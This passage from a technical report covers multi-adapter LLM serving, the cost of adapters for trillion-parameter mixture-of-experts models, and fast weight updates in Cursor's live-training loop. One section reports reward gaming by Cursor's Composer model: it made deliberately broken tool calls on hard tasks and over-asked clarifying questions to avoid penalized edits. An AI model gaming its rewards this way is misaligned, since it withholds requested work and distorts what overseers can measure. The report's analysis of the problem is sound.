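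Reusing the base model's cache exactly requires a different kind of adapter. Activated LoRA trains the adapter to take effect only after a trigger phrase. The model reads everything before the phrase with the base weights, so its cache for that text is identical to the base model's. Li and colleagues measured up to 58 times lower latency when an adapter switched on after a long conversation to produce a short output. This suits a safety check at the end of a conversation, but it works less well for teaching the model about the shop's code, because the adapter can't influence how the model reads the code before the trigger. An operator with ordinary adapters would also have to retrain them all.

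### Have systems really served thousands of adapters?

Some systems that serve many adapters on one base model have been tested with 1,000 or more, but the usual test is much smaller. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 62 such systems. Among the 47 that gave a number for their main experiment, the median was 20 adapters, and only four used 1,000 or more. Ten systems reached 1,000 in their largest experiment of any kind, but these were often separate tests of scale that used random weights or repeated copies of a few trained adapters. MinT, a platform with a catalogue of a million adapter versions, had 64 of them ready in its serving tests.

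Random adapter weights are acceptable for measuring speed, because multiplying by them takes as long as multiplying by trained ones. Tests of compression or cache reuse need trained weights, because the results depend on what the adapters have learned.

The reported speed gains are also hard to compare. Twenty-seven of the papers used vLLM as a baseline, but in at least five different set-ups. Seventeen used vLLM's own support for multiple adapters, and six merged adapters into the model. Others ran the plain base model, placed a separate training program beside the engine, or swapped whole models in and out. dLoRA reported up to 57.9 times the throughput of vLLM with merged weights, while EpiLoRA gained 5 to 9% over a well-tuned version of vLLM's own adapter support. The difference suggests that most of the possible gain came from batching different adapters together, which the standard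 engines now do, so it doesn't show that dLoRA is the better system.

Kliukovkin found no public record of language model requests that identifies which adapter each request used, so researchers have had to invent the pattern of demand or take it from other data. The S-LoRA tests took their "real" workload from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out different models, and treated about 26 separate models as adapters. This is a serious gap because outsiders can't check the pattern of demand, which determines how often a server has to load an adapter.

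The survey also has limits. Its sole author, Kliukovkin, used a language model to help extract the data and ran none of the systems. Small tests don't prove that larger ones would fail. S-LoRA's results were steady up to 2,000 adapters, and the explanation is convincing.

Software that companies can install today uses the early designs. Kliukovkin checked documentation and code in November 2026 and found that vLLM's adapter kernels are credited to Punica, and that the batching in SGLang, another open-source engine, is based on S-LoRA and Punica. Both engines can load and unload adapters while running. They barely support newer designs that need specially trained adapters.

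By default, vLLM keeps one adapter in GPU memory and accepts ranks up to 16, according to KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*. SGLang's default limit is eight adapters per batch. Operators can raise these limits, but each extra slot uses memory that could otherwise hold KV caches. SGLang also lets them pin an important adapter so that the server never evicts it.

Some serving software would make frequent updates awkward. KServe, which manages model servers on a cluster, loads all adapters at start-up and can't add one later. NVIDIA's Dynamo can load, list and remove adapters on a running service, although its support for SGLang is still experimental. The engine llama.cpp lets each request choose an adapter but doesn't batch requests that choose different ones, which loses the main advantage of sharing a base model.

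### Popular adapters and private ones

The limited evidence on demand suggests that a few adapters get most of the use. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a company with more than a thousand adapters in service, where the top five received over 70% of the requests for one model. On a commercial image-generation service that Kliukovkin cites, 5% of adapters accounted for 53.5% of use.

Kliukovkin also took a census of 7,051 public adapters for seven base models. The median rank was 16, and 1% of the adapters received 30% of the month's downloads. Downloads are weaker evidence than requests, since a company might download an adapter once and use it for a year.

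Uneven demand makes caching effective. Suppose a server has 1,000 adapters and room for 100 in GPU memory. If the second most popular adapter gets half as many requests as the first, the third a third as many, and so on, then the top 100 receive 69% of all requests, and the server can answer those without loading an adapter. If all the adapters were equally popular, any 100 would receive only 10%. With a million adapters and room for 1,000, the cached adapters would receive 52% of requests under the uneven pattern and 0.1% under equal popularity. The provider can also merge each of its few most popular adapters into a dedicated copy of the model, as Jaiswal and colleagues suggest.

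Adapters for individual users would lose most of these advantages. No personal adapter would receive a large share of the traffic or justify a merged copy, and two requests in the same batch would rarely need the same adapter. In Punica's test of this situation with 64 requests, the adapter calculation took 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64, compared with about 45 when requests shared adapters. These times are short compared with the rest of the model's computation, but they grow with batch size and rank.

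People work in sessions, so the server can load the programmer's adapter when she starts and keep it loaded until she stops. At the 50 gigabits per second assumed for loading full copies, a 400-megabyte adapter arrives in 64 milliseconds, whereas her private copy of a Composer-sized model would take almost three minutes.

The cost of memory depends on how many users are active at once. If a service has a million users and 1% are active at a time, their adapters take up 4 terabytes, the memory of about 22 B200 GPUs. Renting those GPUs at Ornn's price costs about 14 cents a month per registered user, and storing each user's adapter on disk adds 4 cents. These figures are for a 70-billion-parameter model with rank-16 adapters, and they exclude the extra memory traffic and training.

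Losing the shared cache could use much more GPU memory than the adapters themselves. A typical public adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 80 megabytes. If the service gives every user the same 32,000 tokens of instructions and documents, each active user's private cache of that text takes up 4 gigabytes, about fifty times as much. The extra memory is small for a service with short common instructions, but large for a coding assistant that gives a hundred engineers the same large codebase. That is a good reason to give those engineers a single company adapter.

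## Does sharing still work for models with a trillion parameters?

Customised versions of a trillion-parameter model can probably share one base model, but their adapters are much larger and the evidence is incomplete. Nearly all open models of this size use a mixture-of-experts design, and only three of the 62 serving systems in Kliukovkin's survey target it.

### Why experts make adapters larger

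Each expert is a small network with its own weight matrices, so an adapter that changes every expert needs a separate $A$ and $B$ for each of those matrices. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, compared the sizes of rank-64 adapters for several models:

| Model | Experts per layer | Model size | One adapter | Adapter as share of model | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
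| Llama 3 70B | none (dense) | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 0.8% | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 1.8% | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 4.0% | 63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 10.3% | 16 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has less than half as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but its adapter is six times as large as Llama's. These sizes match those of adapters applied only to the feed-forward layers, which a mixture-of-experts model divides into experts.

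The number of experts can't fully explain the difference, because extra experts make the base model larger too. The shape of the matrices matters more. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter's size as a share of the matrix is

$$\frac{r(d+k)}{dk} = r\left(\frac{1}{d}+\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which grows as the matrix gets narrower. The feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 70B measure 8,192 by 28,672, and a rank-64 adapter adds 1% to them. An expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B measures only 2,048 by 768, and the same rank adds 11%.

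Kimi K2, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, has 60 layers of 384 experts, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048. A rank-64 adapter for all of these matrices would have 41 billion weights and take up 82 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At rank 16 it would take up 20 gigabytes, and at rank 1 about 1.3. With a trillion-weight base model loaded, the rack of 72 GPUs from the earlier examples would have room for about 150 adapters at rank 64, 600 at rank 16 or 9,700 at rank 1, if no memory were set aside for KV caches.

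Memory bandwidth is less of a problem, because each token needs the adapter matrices of only 8 of the 384 experts. For a batch of 870 users with rank-16 adapters, the GPUs would read about 370 gigabytes of adapter weights per step, roughly a third the size of the base model. But storing all 870 adapters would take 18 terabytes, which is more than the 13 terabytes in the whole rack.

A provider could lower the rank for each expert. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of when LoRA matches full training, sets each expert's rank to the total rank divided by the number of active experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has eight active experts. The same rule would shrink the Kimi K2 adapter from 82 gigabytes to 10.

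Adapting only the attention layers, and not the experts, would save far more memory. However, in Thinking Machines' tests on a dense model and Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention-only adapters learned less well than feed-forward adapters. On the dense model, this was true even when both had the same number of weights. By contrast, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rank-32 attention adapters, with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters, matched the mathematics scores of models trained by reinforcement learning. But those adapters learned by copying a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The result shows that a small attention adapter can hold what a model learns from reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that the adapter can learn the same thing from scratch.

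### Moving the adapters to their own GPUs

When GPU memory is full, a request for an adapter that isn't loaded has to wait for other requests to finish. Chen, Ruan and colleagues measured this delay with 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight GPUs. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the 95th-percentile wait for a first token reached hundreds of seconds. Adding GPUs to run more copies of the base model helps little, because each copy takes up most of the added memory.

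The InfiniLoRA system puts the adapters on a separate group of GPUs, called the adapter server, which several copies of the base model share. When a request arrives, the scheduler has the adapter server load the request's adapter. At each layer with experts, the base model's router chooses the experts for a token. The base model's GPU then writes the token's intermediate values straight into the adapter server's memory and, without waiting for a reply, starts multiplying them by the experts' own weights. The adapter server multiplies the same values by the right $A$ and $B$ and sends back the result, and the base model's GPU adds the two results.

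This exchange happens twice per layer, because an expert's last matrix needs the combined result of its first two. The adapter server spreads each layer's experts over a group of several GPUs and gives alternate layers to different groups, so one group can work on a layer while another loads the next.

The adapter adds no delay if its round trip takes no longer than the base model's calculation. In the best arrangement for Mixtral, with a batch of 128, the two took almost the same time, 494 microseconds for the round trip and 492 for the base calculation. With a batch of 256 they took 846 and 763 microseconds, so part of the round trip added delay. Separating the adapters on its own raised the 95th-percentile wait from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. Overlapping the work, loading adapters layer by layer and using faster kernels then cut the wait by a factor of 11.

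For the main comparison, the team ran five mixture-of-experts models on up to 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Requests used 512 adapters, of rank 32 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and rank 64 for the other models. Demand was uneven, with the second most popular adapter getting about 44% as many requests as the first. The targets were a 95th-percentile wait of at most 0.25 seconds for the first token, excluding prompt processing, and an average of at most 0.1 seconds for each later token.

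On the same number of GPUs, InfiniLoRA met both targets at an average of 3.05 times the request rate of vLLM's implementation of S-LoRA's method. Total throughput rose by only 7.3% on average. The main benefit is therefore that fewer requests are held up waiting for an adapter, so a service that tolerates longer waits would gain much less.

The benefit may also be smaller in practice. All five models had random weights, and a trained router may send more tokens to some experts than to others, which would overload the GPUs that hold those experts' adapters. In most tests, half of the GPUs served only adapters. The system can't add GPUs while it is running, and it must restart if one fails. Every model fitted on four GPUs or fewer, so the tests don't show how the design would perform with a trillion parameters. Because demand for personal adapters is more even, the server would also need to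 keep a larger share of them in memory to avoid the same queues.

New hardware could ease the memory limit. *PLoRA* (2026) proposes a large pool of memory with its own processors, which would apply the adapters where they are stored and send only the results to the GPU. With 1,000 adapters and one H100 GPU, the design produced tokens with 6.6 times less delay than S-LoRA on average. But a provider would need purpose-built memory devices.

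### Training adapters at a trillion parameters

The research group Mind Lab built MinT, the platform with the million-adapter catalogue, to handle adapters from training through serving. During reinforcement learning, one set of GPUs generates outputs and another updates the weights. Each update has to reach the GPUs that generate outputs before the next round. The trainer can merge the adapter into the base model and send a complete checkpoint, or it can send the adapter alone to GPUs that already hold the base model.

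*MinT* (2026) compares the two methods on a dense model with 4 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion:

| | 4B, adapter only | 4B, merged | 30B, adapter only | 30B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 0.26 GB | 8.1 GB | 1.7 GB | 61 GB |
| Time to prepare and load | 0.04 s | 72 s | 46 s | 402 s |
| Tokens per second once warm | 15.6 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Sending only the adapter made the step 18.3 times faster for the small model and 2.85 times faster for the larger one, including the time to generate a short test sample. Merged models generate text faster, so this advantage would shrink in training runs with long outputs.

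MinT can also train several adapters on the same GPUs by keeping the base model in memory and swapping in each adapter with its training state. Three reinforcement learning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took 29 minutes this way instead of 51, because one run could use the GPUs while another waited for outputs. On the 30-billion-parameter model, they took 117 minutes instead of 169. Peak memory didn't increase in either case.

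In mixture-of-experts models, tiny numerical differences between the serving and training software can send the same token to different experts, so training may adjust experts that didn't produce the output. MinT records which experts each token used and repeats those choices during training. If it can't reproduce them, it leaves the token out of the update. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of mismatched tokens from 0.0097% to 0.0013%.

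Mind Lab also trained an adapter for Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning on 64 H800 GPUs. The reward rose during training, so adapter training works at 1.04 trillion parameters, though the task was a simple one of combining given numbers to reach a target. A harder test used a model with 235 billion parameters, which reached a peak score of 97% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

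### A million stored, 64 served together

Mind Lab generated a catalogue of one million rank-1 adapters for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The job took 38.5 hours and finished without errors, and all 256 adapters checked from across the catalogue were readable. The adapters were almost certainly not trained individually, because the job produced about seven files per second. The catalogue shows that a provider can store and look up a million versions, which is mostly a file storage problem.

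A server can use far fewer adapters at once. Mind Lab tested one copy of the model on four GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of up to 64 tokens. A single batch used at most 64 different adapters. The server kept up to 550 adapters in main memory, where each took up 587 megabytes, more than five times its size on disk.

With 64 adapters already loaded, MinT started every answer within its five-second target at up to two requests per second, but only 72% of answers at four requests per second. Standard vLLM, with 1,000 adapters in the usual file format, handled nearly the same load with a 95th-percentile wait of 0.8 seconds. Mind Lab cautions that the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the GPUs may not have been the limit and that better software could let MinT handle more requests.

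Cold loads, where the adapter wasn't already in memory, were much slower. When 16 requests each needed a different missing adapter, the server loaded the adapters one after another. The first was ready after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23.3 seconds. In another test, with requests for 64 adapters, the slowest 5% of answers took at least 21 seconds if the adapters were in memory and at least 200 seconds if they weren't.

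The adapters were slow to load because each was split into so many small matrices. With 48 layers, 128 experts per layer, three matrices per expert and both an $A$ and a $B$ for each matrix, an adapter has 36,864 matrices for the experts alone, and the attention layers add 384. Nearly all are 4 kilobytes or smaller, and the server has to create and register each one separately. MinT's packed format joins them into 672 larger blocks. The file shrank by only 5%, but the server loaded it 8.5 to 8.7 times faster, in about 0.16 seconds. Standard vLLM can't read the packed format. An adapter for Kimi K2 would have about 138,000 matrices for its experts, so packing would matter even more there.

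Faster loading didn't solve the whole problem. Mind Lab added 32 new adapters to a busy server and tried three ways of making them available:

| Method | 95th-percentile wait for existing users | Effect on new adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Available at once | 24.0 s, with 10 waits over 20 s | Loading takes up to 47 s for 95% of requests |
| Available at once, with limits on loading | 9.7 s | Loading takes up to 295 s for 95% of requests |
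| Available only after loading | 9.6 s | No loading delay, but preparation takes 409 s |

The last method hides the delay from users by keeping an adapter unavailable until it is ready. This suits planned updates, since users can continue with the old version for seven more minutes. It is less useful when someone returns after a week and the server has removed their adapter from memory. Loading up to four adapters at a time cut the preparation time to 358 seconds, but existing users then waited more than 20 seconds on 33 occasions.

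The 409 seconds come to almost 13 seconds per adapter, even with packed files. If a million users each received a weekly update, about 21 of these four-GPU servers would be loading new adapters at any given time, which is a small number for a service of that size. But a rank-1 adapter for Kimi K2 is about twelve times as large as one for the 30-billion-parameter model, and all of MinT's detailed serving tests used the smaller model. Mind Lab has trained an adapter at a trillion parameters and managed a million adapters at 30 billion, but those results don't establish that a service could manage a million adapters at a trillion parameters.

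### How small can an adapter be and still learn?

Whether sharing still works at this scale depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning usually gives a long answer a single score. Thinking Machines argues that each answer therefore gives the model about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce given text, and each token carries roughly one bit.

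In one of the company's mathematics experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At an estimated one bit of information per answer, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights. If each weight can store about two bits, the adapter has almost 20 times the capacity it needs. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in these experiments, within measurement noise.

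Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA needs at least one new number for every row and column of a matrix. TinyLoRA instead reuses the strongest patterns in the existing matrix and trains only a short list of numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_u$ that control how to mix them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^\top.$$

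Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original matrix $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Layers can share $v$, so an adapter for the whole model can be as small as one number.

Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same 120 numbers reached only 84%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach the result of full training, which is encouraging for trillion-parameter models.

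But the 26 bytes probably did not teach the model much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. The size of the gain also depends on how one tests the untrained model. Another set of results in the same paper starts at 88% and reaches 92%. The tasks were all mathematical, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had already seen similar problems.

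Learning new facts takes more adapter capacity. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random tokens, which a model can't guess or compress. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, compared with 3.95 for full training of the same small model. At two bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes.

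At one bit per token, 10 megabytes corresponds to 80 million tokens of ordinary text, which would take someone writing 10,000 tokens a day 22 years to produce. A large company's code and documents could exceed 80 million tokens, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns less efficiently than full training once the data exceeds the adapter's capacity.

Tan and colleagues also tested how much each kind of training stores by hiding random two-digit codes in the training data, which the model could learn only by memorising them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so almost never received a reward. In a separate test with eight-digit numbers, supervised training stored 17% of the information when a number appeared once in the data, and 90% when it appeared 16 times.

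In the online shop example, rewards could teach an assistant to store prices in whole cents, because it will sometimes do so by chance. But rewards alone are very unlikely to teach it the name of a function that only the shop's programmers know. To learn the name, it would have to train on text that contains it, probably several times.

Researchers disagree about how best to add capacity. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that low-rank adapters can store more knowledge per weight than higher-rank ones, which favours dividing facts among many small adapters. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for random tokens: adapters stored 2.4 bits per weight at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16. Their experiments ran for much longer than ordinary fine-tuning, which may have given the larger adapters time to reach their full capacity.

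### The bill for 100 million users

An adapter in MinT's catalogue is about 0.1 gigabytes. One adapter of that size for each of 100 million users would take up 10 million gigabytes, or 10 petabytes. At the $0.10 per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, storing them would cost $1 million a month, or one cent per user.

GPU memory costs 350 times as much per gigabyte as disk storage. A B200 with 186 gigabytes costs about $6,500 a month at Ornn's price, or $35 per gigabyte. Memory therefore costs more than storage when more than one user in 350 is active at once. If 1% of the 100 million users are active at once, their adapters fill about 540 GPUs, which cost $3.5 million a month.

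Loading could be an even greater burden. If each user starts one session a day, the service has to load an average of 1,160 adapters per second. At MinT's 0.16 seconds for a packed adapter, this would keep about 185 four-GPU servers loading continuously. Unpacked adapters would require about 1,600 servers. At the 13 seconds per adapter that Mind Lab measured on a busy server, the service would need almost 15,000. Those servers could still answer other requests while loading, but more slowly.

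For a model the size of Kimi K2, the monthly cost per user depends mainly on the rank:

| Rank | Adapter size | Disk storage | GPU memory, with 1% of users active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 GB | $0.13 | $0.45 |
| 16 | 20 GB | $2.04 | $7.10 |
| 64 | 82 GB | $8.20 | $28.50 |

At rank 64, GPU memory for the adapter alone would cost more than a $20 subscription. At rank 1, storage and memory together would cost less than a dollar. A rank-1 adapter for a model this large would still have about 640 million weights, 16 times as many as the rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, so one person's lessons would probably fit. The usable capacity may be lower, however, since training on a fact changes only the experts that its tokens pass through, and Tan and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters.

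## How quickly can new weights be trained and put into a running service?

Cursor can now turn users' reactions into a tested new checkpoint in about five hours, for one model that everyone shares. Copying the weights to the servers usually takes under a minute of that, and a server pauses for about 30 seconds to swap them in. Collecting feedback, training and testing take up the rest.

### Five hours from reaction to release

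In the cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, the Cursor application records how people respond to Composer's work. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, and training uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites. These include CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

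A product needs a lot of traffic to supply this cycle with data, but it can be smaller than ChatGPT. At Composer 2.5's prices, five billion tokens would cost customers between $2,500 (all input) and $12,500 (all output). The product would need roughly that much in sales every five hours.

Speed matters because Cursor wants the training to be on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers written with its current weights. Once the weights change, rewards for earlier answers apply to a model that is no longer in use. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

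Live feedback is also noisier than feedback from simulated tasks. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the generating side of Composer's training, mentions 16 or 128 attempts in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast. Training then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

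$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts at a task succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each success scores 0.75 above the group average and each failure 0.25 below it. A live user gives the model only one attempt, so there is no group average to show whether a complaint means that the answer was poor or that the task was hard. Live training needs large batches because of this uncertainty.

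Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, added on the podcast that live training leaves GPUs idle for long periods while they wait for new data. It also can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one for long enough to improve it. Cursor therefore does most of the training on simulated tasks and uses live feedback to refine the resulting model.

A newer method might extract more from each mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point where the model went wrong. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the tools that do. With $x$ for the conversation so far and $f$ for the hint, training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with it:

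$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \longrightarrow \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f \oplus x).$$

This method trains the lesson from the context into the weights, and it targets the exact step that went wrong instead of the whole session. Cursor used it while developing Composer 2.5. Applying it to live users' corrections would be a natural next step, since a correction is a kind of hint.

Cursor tested the live training on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the updated model and comparing the results. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margins of error or the number of updates behind these modest gains, so the gain from a single five-hour cycle can't be calculated from these figures.

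### How Composer gamed its rewards

If a successful edit earns a reward of 1 and a failed edit earns −1, a model that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average by attempting the edit. When $p$ is below one half, any action that earns 0 is better than attempting the edit, and Composer found two such actions.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

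Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, since Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous. But nothing in the reward function limited how often it asked, and the share of responses that included an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

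Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to hide from live users than from a benchmark, because users notice when the work isn't done. In the second case, however, the correction came from Cursor's staff, who were tracking the editing rate, rather than from users' reactions. A model that avoids risky edits might even score better on the first measure in the Composer 1.5 test, since the easy edits it still makes are more likely to stay in the code.

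### Would the same loop work elsewhere?

Cursor gets feedback on Composer unusually quickly. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, and Cursor can easily record whether they keep it. Developers of a model that gives legal or medical advice might wait weeks to find out whether the advice was good. Even for coding, the advantage may shrink as agents take on tasks that last several hours. Cassano said Cursor was then trying to shorten its cycle but would have to lengthen it again for longer tasks.

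Composer also has a narrow purpose. Cassano said that Cursor cares about software engineering inside its own product and wants to devote the model's whole capacity to it. Few customers will mind if an update makes Composer worse at poetry or history, but the provider of a general assistant can't ignore such losses.

Cursor made Composer 2 and 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, a model built by the Chinese AI lab Moonshot, and their broad abilities came from that model. However, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor's additional training.

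It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. The company described it in March 2026, but its accounts of later models emphasise other methods. Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base model as Composer 2 and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In April Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, and by May the two were training a larger model together. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5, released in July, alongside Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes how the two companies made the August model with a longer training run, examples generated by Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on prepared tasks. It doesn't mention learning from live users.

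Cursor's product page still offers Composer 2.5 and links to the article on real-time learning, but the link does not prove that real-time learning continues. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the renamed product keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so the means to collect feedback may well have survived the takeover.

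### Moving a trillion weights

Developers of reinforcement learning systems have already had to solve the problem of distributing new weights, because the GPUs that generate answers need them after every training step.

A 400-gigabit-per-second network card would need 21 seconds to send Composer's 1,040 gigabytes of weights. Many older systems gather all the weights on one training GPU before sending them out, so the transfer can go no faster than that GPU's network card. An update to a trillion-parameter model could take tens to hundreds of seconds.

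*fabric-lib* (2025) describes a communication library from the AI search company Perplexity that removes this bottleneck. At the start, the software works out once which training GPU holds each piece of the model and which generating GPU needs it. After each step, all the training GPUs write their pieces directly into the generating GPUs' memory at the same time. Updating a model the size of Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs took 1.3 seconds.

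Preparing and loading new weights now often takes longer than sending them over the network. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending 260 gigabytes took about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, and most of the total time went to gathering, converting and loading the weights. The weights must be converted because training and serving software store them differently. The two may split a matrix across different numbers of GPUs, order its rows differently or use different levels of precision.

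Jiang, Hsia and colleagues found in *WeightBridge* (2026) that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weight transfers. Their software automatically works out how the two arrangements correspond and plans the transfers so that no piece is sent more often than necessary. The benefit grows with the number of copies of the model. With 16 copies, an existing method took 34 times as long because all the copies requested weights from the same sources.

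A public service would run many more than 16 copies of the model, but its servers can pass the new weights to one another. If every server that has the weights sends them to one more server each round, they can go from one server to 1,024 in ten rounds. At 21 seconds a round, this would take three and a half minutes.

### Sending only what changed

A step of reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged in the 16-bit format that servers usually use. This format can store only certain values, and those near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If a training step moves a weight near 0.01 by 0.000001, the rounded value changes only about once in sixty times.

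Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that in models with at most 7 billion parameters, more than 98% of the stored weights stayed the same between updates, even when the updates were up to eight training steps apart. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% stayed the same.

A server therefore needs only the changed weights and their positions. If each position takes four bytes and each new value two, changing 1% of the weights requires sending 6 bytes for every 100 weights instead of 200, about 33 times less data. *SparseRL-Sync* reduced the data sent by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 after further compression. Sending the changed values reproduces the new weights exactly, whereas BitDelta only approximates a variant's weights.

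Cursor used the same idea to train Composer 2 on GPUs in several parts of the world. Each training GPU keeps its last upload, compares it with the new weights and sends the compressed difference to ordinary cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe download the differences and rebuild the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts each difference at a few gigabytes. On the podcast, Dzhulgakov gave a more cautious estimate of one twentieth of the full model, or about 50 gigabytes. He said that sending it usually took less than a minute, and a few minutes in the worst conditions.

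According to Cassano, Cursor's live training uses the same system. Its updates may produce larger differences because each takes a bigger step than an update in simulation. But even the full 1,040 gigabytes would take under three minutes to transfer at 50 gigabits per second, about 1% of the five-hour cycle.

The pause to swap the weights is an even smaller problem, since 30 seconds every five hours is less than 0.2% of a server's time. It would become serious only if updates were much more frequent. A 30-second pause every five minutes, for example, would use up a tenth of the capacity.

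Smaller models don't always update faster. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports about 12 seconds to send and apply the changes to a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 59 to 89 seconds for two alternatives. *fabric-lib* reports only 1.3 seconds for a trillion parameters. The hardware was different, but the gap suggests that the network and software can matter more than model size. Providers that train only an adapter, as MinT does, have far less data to send.

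### Requests in progress and old caches

When new weights arrive, a busy server is partway through many answers. It can finish them with the old weights, which delays the switch, or change weights in the middle of an answer. Cursor changed weights mid-answer when training Composer 2, so that the later parts of a long session came from a more recent model. This suits training, where data from a more recent model is more useful, but a paying customer may prefer that one version finish the job.

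The KV cache also complicates updates, because it holds keys and values computed with the old weights. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears the cache after every update so that the model never combines results from two versions. Steps in progress wait for the update to finish.

Clearing the cache forces the server to process every open conversation again. In the *fabric-lib* tests, a model with 235 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs took 2.2 seconds to process 32,000 tokens and 16.7 seconds to process 128,000. Someone in a long coding session would notice the longer delay, but only once per update.

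Rereading conversations after each update takes little total work for a service that updates a few times a day. Suppose a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs is handling 130 conversations of 25,000 tokens each with a model like Composer. Rereading them all takes about 0.6 seconds at the rack's peak speed for one-byte weights, or roughly two seconds at a third of that speed. These figures leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows quickly in long conversations. People who have stepped away from a conversation also lose their stored cache and have to wait when they return.

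A provider could keep the old cache and accept a slight mismatch. The tests in which adapters shared a cache are a poor guide to the resulting loss of accuracy, because two adapters trained for different tasks probably differ much more than two successive checkpoints of one model.

Large services can avoid most of the disruption by updating a few servers at a time. With 100 copies of the model and a 30-second pause for each, updating them one after another takes 50 minutes and never takes more than 1% of capacity offline. New conversations can go to the updated servers while the others finish their current work. The service runs two versions during the update, but it has to do that anyway to compare them on live users.

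The provider also needs to keep earlier checkpoints in case it has to roll back. Saving one every five hours produces 146 a month. Storing each in full at the $0.10 per gigabyte assumed earlier would cost about $15,000 a month. Storing one full copy and 145 differences of 50 gigabytes each would cost about $830, but restoring a checkpoint would then mean applying the differences in order. Storing occasional full copies, as Dzhulgakov said the Composer system also does, shortens this process.

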